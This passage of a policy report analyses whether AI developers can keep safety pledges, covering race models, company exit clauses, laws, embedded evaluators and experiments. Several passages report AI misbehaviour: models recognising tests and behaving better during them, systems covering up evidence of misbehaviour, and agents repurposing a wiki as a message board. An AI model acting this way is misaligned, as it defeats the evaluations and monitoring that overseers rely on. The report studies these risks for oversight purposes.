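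Honest refusers come to dominate when the risk of disaster is low, punishers when it is moderate, and unconditionally safe developers when it is high. Punishers race against anyone that won't commit, so refusers can't exploit them, and which of the two spreads depends on how well each does against its own kind. At a 60% risk of disaster, two punishers earn 51 each (less any cost of making the commitment), while two refusers earn 31 each. At a 20% risk, two refusers earn 62 each and their strategy spreads.

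Without a penalty, a developer that breaks its pledge while facing a 60% risk would earn 61 against an honest partner, compared with 51 for keeping its word. The penalty in the model is a loss of speed. A punisher can cut a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 while its own drops from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the honest developer moving faster. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheater, the punisher stops while the cheater keeps moving, and some cheaters survive in the population.

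Han and colleagues also model a version in which an outside institution punishes cheaters, without reducing the honest partner's payoff. The results are similar, though a weaker penalty does less to stop unsafe development in the middle range.

The paper compares both versions of the pledge with blanket penalties, which punish all unsafe development, whether or not the developer promised to avoid it. Pledges do better in two situations. When the risk is low and punishment takes few resources, blanket penalties push developers into safety work that leaves them worse off, while pledges don't penalize developers who honestly refuse to commit. When the risk is moderate and punishment takes many resources, blanket penalties leave a lot of unsafe development, and pledges reduce it. At risks of 75% and above, safe development is dominant under both approaches.

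The case against blanket regulation looks weaker when we include harm to people other than the developers. The "low" range includes risks of up to one in three, and racing is better there only because the model counts just the developers' earnings. At a 20% risk, racing earns each developer 10.6 more per round than safety does. We calculate that safety would still be better for society at that risk if each disaster caused other people losses about 70% as large as the developer's.

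Han and colleagues also make the strong assumption that these pledges are binding once made. They don't explain how one AI company would slow another down, but they suggest legal contracts, which courts would have to enforce, or damage to the public reputation of a company that breaks its pledge.

### "We will if they will"

Hassabis made his support for a pause conditional on what other companies did. A conditional promise suits an assurance game, where a developer wants to wait if its rival does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 1 by breaking the promise, so the penalty for breaking it would have to be greater than 1.

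If developer A promises to wait only if B does, and B promises to wait only if A does, both can keep their promises whether they both wait or both race. For the promises to lead to waiting, one developer has to start waiting first, or both have to start at the same time.

Waiting first is less risky if the other developer can see it. In the assurance game, when both developers must choose at the same moment, each needs to think its rival is at least 50% likely to wait. A developer that can visibly wait first earns 3 if the rival follows and 0 if it doesn't, compared with 1 if both race. It should therefore wait first if it thinks the rival is more than one third likely to follow.

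That figure rises if the rival can't reliably tell whether the first developer is waiting. Suppose the rival has only a 50% chance of confirming the wait, and otherwise assumes there is none and releases. The first developer then needs to be 67% confident that its rival is willing to follow. If the chance of confirmation is below a third, going first is never worthwhile. Each developer would also prefer the other to go first, since the second one to wait earns the same 3 without the risk of being left with nothing.

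A larger group makes a conditional promise harder to trigger. If a developer waits only when all three of its rivals do, and each is independently 80% likely to, the condition has a 51% chance of being met. With five rivals, the chance falls to 33%. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty shows how this can stall an agreement. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, and three decades later some still haven't.

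One advantage of the treaty's design is that no country has to bind itself before the others do. AI developers could likewise sign a pledge that takes effect on a fixed date once enough of them have joined. They would still need to agree on how many is enough and how to check that everyone has started following it.

### Exit clauses

An exit clause lets a developer relax its pledge, for example if a rival hasn't matched it. Several developers have included such clauses in their safety frameworks, which are published rules for responding to dangerous capabilities with specific safeguards or a halt.

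Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic said the October 2024 version kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

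Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what the company will do in particular competitive situations. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

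| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
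| It has strong evidence of a competitor's better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close, and it lacks strong evidence that every competitor is safe | None in the appendix | No |

We added the last row, which follows from the other three. It describes the situation in which competitive pressure is strongest.

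Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on all developers. If one paused while the others carried on, it wrote, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they gave it a weak case for persuading others to act.
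- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and made the higher safety levels easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the levels' purpose.

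The change was smaller than Anthropic's summary implies. The company wrote that its previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but a footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

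OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser. It describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and notes that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

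Game theory gives some support to clauses like these. A firm that holds back whatever its rival does gives the rival no reason to hold back, as we saw with the careful developer that refused to race. A trigger strategy, in which a firm holds back only as long as its rival does, is a promise with an exit clause. If a company would abandon an unconditional pledge under pressure, leaving out the condition doesn't make the pledge more believable.

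It matters, though, what a pledge requires when nobody knows how careful a rival is being. OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place until OpenAI confirms that a rival has released something dangerous. The second row of Anthropic's table requires a delay only once Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors are safe. Since developers can see so little of each other's safety work, Anthropic will usually lack that evidence and so have no duty to delay under that row.

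Critics can therefore fairly say that such a pledge stops applying when it is needed. The company that benefits from the exit also decides whether the conditions for it have been met. Anthropic changed its policy before the danger it described had appeared, writing that "this situation has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause at least limits how far standards can fall, but only to the level of the least careful developer that has released a comparable system.

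Some of Anthropic's rules make it harder for the company to use competition as an excuse. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. To change the policy itself, the board only has to consult the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, although most of the changes were small.

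Rivals can't rely in advance on a promise to consider pausing. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, includes a sentence added in April stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic did later pause the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

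*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met one of its policy's most serious thresholds, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold committed the company to more security research, fuller records of its internal AI work and outside review of its risk reports, but didn't automatically require a halt.

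The timing was also open to dispute. METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed. Even with unusually good access, outsiders couldn't say for certain whether a condition in the pledge had been met.

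### Laws that hold developers to their own words

A government can let developers write their own safety rules and then punish them for breaking those rules. California has done this since January 2026 under a law known as SB 53. Developers of the most powerful models must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

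The fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough for the law to cover it, and far less for the biggest developers. The fine alone would hardly outweigh the profit from an early release, so the law probably depends more on publicity and on companies' reluctance to break any law.

Developers also control which commitments they are legally required to keep. They can change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements like California's and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if Anthropic misrepresented what it was doing under the voluntary policy.

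In an early dispute over the California law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Askell and colleagues had warned that a vague agreement leaves no definite breach to respond to, and making the agreement legally binding doesn't remove that problem.

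New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law, but its maximum penalty is higher, at $3 million for repeat violations. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must write a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

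Existing laws against deception may also cover safety pledges. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and it has often done so when firms broke their privacy promises. A company's first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine, but breaking the order can lead to a large fine. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order.

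Investors can sue a company that misleads them when it sells shares, which may explain why some of the frankest statements about Anthropic's threshold appeared in its share prospectus. In October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. It declared on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

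All these laws penalise a company for breaking a clear promise, which gives it a reason to make vaguer ones. Anthropic describes the safety goals in its new roadmap as "not hard commitments", which is honest but leaves little for a regulator to enforce. In Han and colleagues' model, developers that would have kept a firm promise compete unsafely against a developer that refuses to make one. The laws include no such response from rivals.

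### Reputation and the "race to the top"

Staff and customers can punish a developer without any law by going elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes this as the basis of a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

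In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that a developer more careful than its rival attracts recruits and customers worth *x*, and the rival loses the same amount. Holding back alone now earns *x* instead of 0, and releasing early alone earns 4 − *x* instead of 4. If *x* is more than 1, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Reputation can solve the problem completely, but only if it is worth more than the gain from releasing early.

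That condition is much easier to meet for cheap practices than for long delays. A company might publish a better safety report to avoid losing a few good researchers, but it is less likely to give up months of sales to keep them. Anthropic's promise to copy competitors' safeguards applies only to those it could adopt at similar or lower cost, and doesn't necessarily require it to delay a release.

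Anthropic's evidence also concerns less demanding practices. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies built similar filters against biological weapons. But Google DeepMind's framework came eight months later, just before the Seoul summit, where governments were asking companies for such documents, so it is hard to separate the influence of Anthropic's example from that of government pressure.

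Amodei acknowledges that under this strategy a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety standards, but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this is a bad tradeoff if, as he believes, even Anthropic's standards are far too low, because rivals then copy both the inadequate precautions and the speed. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks this works less well.

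Mowshowitz also doubts that recruits always give their real reasons. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

A developer can earn a stronger reputation by doing something that a less careful rival wouldn't find worthwhile, which economists call a costly signal. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances that are hard to see from outside leave it no choice. This matters because a sacrifice is convincing only if others can tell that the company had a choice.

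Employees are better placed than customers to judge whether a developer is keeping its pledge. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and doesn't let non-disparagement agreements stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But since July 2026 it has guaranteed fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, saying that some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew. Other staff still see a version with minimal redactions, but fewer people can now check the full reports against what they know.

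## How outside evaluators check a developer's safety work

A developer's employees see its safety work every day, but rivals have to rely on what the company publishes and what outsiders find out. In every row of this table except the last, the developer has a say in who examines its work.

| Source | What the evaluator sees | When others hear | Who chooses the evaluator | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
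| The company's own reports | Anything, but the company selects what to publish | Usually at release or later | The company tests itself | Everyone |
| Government institutes | The model, often for a few days | Around release, if at all | The company can refuse access | The company, and sometimes the public |
| Outside reviews | The company's arguments and some internal evidence | Weeks or months later | The company | The company, then the public after redactions |
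| Embedded evaluators | Internal data, tools and staff | Weeks or months later | The company | The company, then the public after redactions |
| Staff who speak out | Whatever they come across at work | Often months later | Nobody | Executives, and sometimes the press |

### Reports, tests and reviews

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The company decides what goes into both. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too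 high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. A rival who read only the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic that the company was still below its threshold.

Companies can also delay disclosing bad news. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did.

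Government institutes test the model itself. The UK AISI tests models before and after release and works with companies to fix the weaknesses it finds. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release and shared their findings with Anthropic, according to a copy of their summary on Longterm Wiki. But a company can refuse an institute access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1, or give it only a few days to test, as with Claude Opus 4.6.

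Outside reviewers can examine a company's reasoning as well as its model. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its own models. METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It did not think this process would have withstood a developer trying to game it. Still, in May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

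Outside evaluators often need the developer's help to test a model well. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an early audit by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic had expected the audit to be straightforward, but had to provide full-time support. The auditors kept some of their methods secret so that the company couldn't influence the results. After reading the report, Anthropic's staff realised they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour. An audit may therefore find nothing only because the auditors didn't know how to bring out the model's full capabilities.

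Staff can notice problems much earlier than any of these outsiders, but the public may not hear about them for a long time. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and their warnings became public only afterward.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer permanently host a team of them. They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". Anthropic committed to hosting a team without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require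 the other developers to do the same.

Amodei cited a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own employees. In the United States, these supervisors are government employees whom the bank can't send away, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. Their findings are generally confidential, but rival banks don't need to see them because the regulator can act on a problem itself. A voluntary pledge between AI developers has no such regulator, so if the only response to a breach is for rivals to stop cooperating, they have to know about it.

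In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which had tested earlier models. It was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but EconoTimes noted that it can require redactions. These can remove non-public evidence for METR's conclusions. METR may then disclose that Anthropic required redactions and say whether its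 findings depended on the missing material.

METR's staff began the first large study under this arrangement at Anthropic on August 12, before Amodei published his proposal, and finished on October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

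Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told the evaluators it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, and the redactions may even be good for safety, but Anthropic made them specifically to keep the evidence from rivals.

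Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. That split may be the most useful thing an evaluator could measure when checking a pledge to slow down. In Gan's model of the race, for example, the share of computing power spent on capability research determines a lab's speed.

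### How independent are they?

METR takes no payment for these assessments and is funded by donations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. It also depends on the companies for continued access. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it studied four developers in early 2026, METR admitted that this had affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

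Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and employs people who are too close to those they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the team that studied Anthropic's research speed had received a job offer from the company. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

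METR criticized the February risk report, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access three months later. This is some evidence against the idea that METR can't risk offending the company. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. Anthropic could end METR's access if it disliked the findings, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

Other developers have given evaluators shorter access. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring. Google and Meta took part in the study for the *Frontier Risk Report*, but the study covered only a month. The White House Accord commits its signatories to working with outside auditors or evaluators,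 a looser promise than permanent access. In his November essay, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law.

Even ordinary model testing is uneven. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations that METR has carried out since 2023. METR did twelve of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three, all of Chinese models, without the developer's involvement.

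### Getting the news to rivals in time

An evaluator could do excellent work and still not help a pledge hold. Rivals learn nothing if it reports only to the company, and a public report may come too late or leave out what they need to know. METR's dates give an idea of how long the detection lag can be.

| METR's publication (2026) | What it assessed | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Report of February 11 | March 12 | 4 weeks |
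| *Frontier Risk Report* | Four developers, February 16 to March 16 | May 19 | 9 weeks from the end |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed | August 12 to October 29 | November 5 | 1 week from the end |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | Models as of July 15 | November 5 | 16 weeks |

A developer can release another model, perhaps two, in sixteen weeks. A delay that long makes a pledge noticeably harder to sustain in the repeated-release example, though the effect is smaller in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

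A bigger problem is that METR's reports assessed danger and research speed, and a rival can't easily infer from either whether a developer has kept a promise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about safety are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. An evaluator could confirm that a developer had used no more than 30% of its computing power for capability research in a given month, but it couldn't confirm that the developer was taking "adequate time" over safety unless developers had agreed on what that means.

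Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible. She says competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Published evidence also lets outsiders judge whether the evaluators are competent. But publishing the evidence that would best convince a rival that a developer is going slowly may also speed up the rival's own work.

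Developers could avoid this problem by letting an evaluator publish a short monthly statement on whether they were within the agreed limit. The statement would reach rivals quickly and reveal very little. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, so they would probably want a say in choosing it. The evaluator would also need to be free to announce that a company had ended its access. In the study for the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let companies drop out silently before they had approved the use of any non-public information. If a company could leave a monitoring scheme silently, its rivals might keep holding back without knowing it had quit.

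An evaluator that works with several rivals is well placed to reassure each of them about the others. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its current rules make it harder to play this role. For its most sensitive work on unreleased models, METR tells only the researchers directly involved which developer they are working with. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*. These precautions help persuade companies to give METR access, so it would need new agreements with all of them before it could report to rivals.

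The AI Futures Project has suggested a much more radical arrangement, "total research transparency", for a deal between the United States and China (discussed in Cotra, 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Researchers on each side could see nearly everything the other side's researchers see and run the same experiments. If companies did this, they could detect broken pledges almost immediately, but each would have to give its rivals the research it hoped to profit from. No arrangement developers have tried so far gives rivals prompt confirmation that a pledge still holds.

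### Models that recognise a test

Even a developer that hides nothing may be unable to prove that its model is safe. Evaluators usually judge a model by how it behaves in tests, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, because such behaviour could weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment.

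Suppose, as an invented example, that one model in five has dangerous aims, and that a test catches 90% of those models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, that chance rises to about 12%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so an evaluator can't simply correct for the problem.

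Other ways of checking a model may also get harder. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK institute, draws partly on 25 expert interviews to examine how developers and outsiders might lose the ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

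A model's ability to recognize tests is less of a problem for pledges about effort or pace, because an evaluator can count the staff and computing power a company devotes to safety without relying on how the model behaves in a test. Rivals may therefore find it easier to hold each other to a slower pace than to a promise that their models are safe. But a developer could keep to the agreed pace and still release a dangerous model, because neither it nor the evaluator knows how much safety work is enough.

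## What experiments and other industries show about keeping such agreements

The thresholds in the earlier sections depend on companies working out their best plan and following it. People in experiments often don't do this. Companies in other industries have been keeping or breaking similar agreements for decades.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a game in which 340 people recruited online played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more in that round whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

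Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but, unlike the loser, risked losing everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% cap therefore had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

| Cap on the risk | Average points each if both always choose Safe | If both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
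|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Two players do better if both stay safe once the cap is above about 13%. If each player picks one course and sticks to it, the paper predicts only unsafe play below a cap of 51.5% and only safe play above 92.1%. Between those caps, both are equilibria, as in the assurance game. The groups with caps of 60% and 90% were both in this range, and neither settled on safe play.

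These thresholds change once players can react to each other. A rival can then easily exploit a player who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on, which keeps the rival half a step ahead at little risk. Among the four strategies in the paper, the only equilibrium at the 90% cap is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

In their main planned comparison, the researchers found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often under the 10% cap, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The higher rate of Unsafe choices was also not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for such differences between the groups.

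The researchers found the effects of the rival's behaviour and of falling behind in analyses they had not planned in advance. In these analyses, a player who has just chosen Safe and would otherwise be 50% likely to choose Unsafe next is about 65% likely to do so if the rival has just chosen Unsafe. In the planned analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the likelihood rises only to 57%, and the increase narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

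The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But we calculate from the same regression that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. The first case is more relevant to a pledge because it resembles the situation of a developer that has kept its word and is falling behind.

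The players couldn't talk or make promises, so the experiment didn't test a pledge. They were also equally matched, saw each other's choices perfectly and played about nine small rounds. AI developers have fewer rounds, with more at stake in each, and some start far ahead. Only the winner faced the danger in the experiment, while an AI disaster could ruin everyone. Even so, the experiment gives reason not to assume that a large risk to a company's own future will make it careful.

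### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) put seven models in the same race, with each model playing both companies. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

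GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues compared all the games with eleven common patterns of moves. People showed all eleven, while 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none. Every Claude Opus 5 game fitted one of just two patterns. That model chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap, which is close to what would earn a pair the most and far from how people played.

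The share of unsafe choices also rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious. A researcher could therefore get almost any result by choosing the model and the wording. Among people, willingness to gamble, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. An older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the players' positions correctly only 22% of the time. The paper reports no such test for the seven main models.

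Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for people in this game, and nothing suggests they are better at standing in for the board of an AI company. This is a reason to be cautious about *The Oracle's Gambit*, which polled language models for the inputs to its simulations of early access for defenders.

### Does a longer future help?

Economists have run many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. Participants played a series of games, each with a new partner and an unknown number of rounds. The table shows how many people the paper's regression predicts will cooperate in the first round, using the payoffs from one early experiment.

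| Chance of another round | In their first game | In their seventh | In their fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The chance of another round hardly affects whether beginners cooperate. After playing many complete games, they learn to cooperate when that chance is high and not to when it is low. AI developers will play their game only once, so the first column may be the best guide to their behavior. But executives have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and more time to think.

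In experiments, people were more likely to cooperate when the chance of another round was high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, but even then many did not. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated when the chance was above that threshold, compared with 14% when it was below.

Much of the remaining variation in cooperation depends on how much a player loses by cooperating with a cheater, which isn't part of the usual threshold for when cooperation is possible. Two experiments had an 87.5% chance of another round, and both were well within the range where theory allows cooperation. When the loss was small, 86% of people cooperated, but only about a third did when it was about ten times as large, even though the gain from cheating was only slightly larger.

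Dal Bó and Fréchette found that a better guide is how confident a player must be that its partner will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. By that measure, cooperation is fragile at a continuation weight of 0.6 and much less fragile at 0.79 in the earlier version of Qi's example, where a firm loses 0.1 if it waits while a rival races. Using the same payoffs in the survey's regression, we estimate that 52% to 55% of beginners would start by cooperating, and that both members of a pair would do so less than a third of the time.

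The laboratory evidence also supports the worry about an endgame, since cooperation usually collapses near the end of a game with a known last round. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, participants could make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't, and they cooperated less if it was the last. Goodwill doesn't seem to prevent this, since the survey found that most people cooperate because it benefits them in the long run. A developer that expects the next model to settle the race would no longer have that reason to cooperate.

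### Playing with a poor view of the other side

In some experiments, players cannot see everything the other player does. The first three rows of this table come from an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, the next two from one by Matsushima and Toyama, and the last two from one by Feinberg and Snyder. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe all three.

| What players learn | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| The other's exact choice | 65% |
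| A report that is wrong 10% of the time, which both players see | 73% |
| A report that is wrong 10% of the time, which only one player sees | 61% |
| A private report that is right 90% of the time | 78% |
| A private report that is right 60% of the time | 44% |
| Only their own payoff, which chance sometimes lowers, with an explanation afterwards | 68% |
| The same, with no explanation | 21% |

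Only rows from the same experiment are comparable, since the payoffs differed. Moderately unreliable information did little harm, but very unreliable information did a lot. According to the survey, the 44% is about what one would expect if the players never met again. The last two rows come from only 16 people, but they suggest that it helps a great deal to find out later whether a bad result was someone's fault. An outside evaluator could find this out for developers when a rival's new model is surprisingly strong.

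People were also more tolerant when mistakes were possible. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Strategies that ignored a first offence or later forgave it accounted for 74% of play, compared with 47% when no choices were reversed. Many players retaliated only after two or three uncooperative moves in a row.

Players can tolerate a few bad signs from a rival when the game is long. They could expect about ten rounds in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, and about thirty in Matsushima and Toyama's. A developer that expects only two or three more model generations can't wait for three bad signs before it responds, so it would need much better information than these players had.

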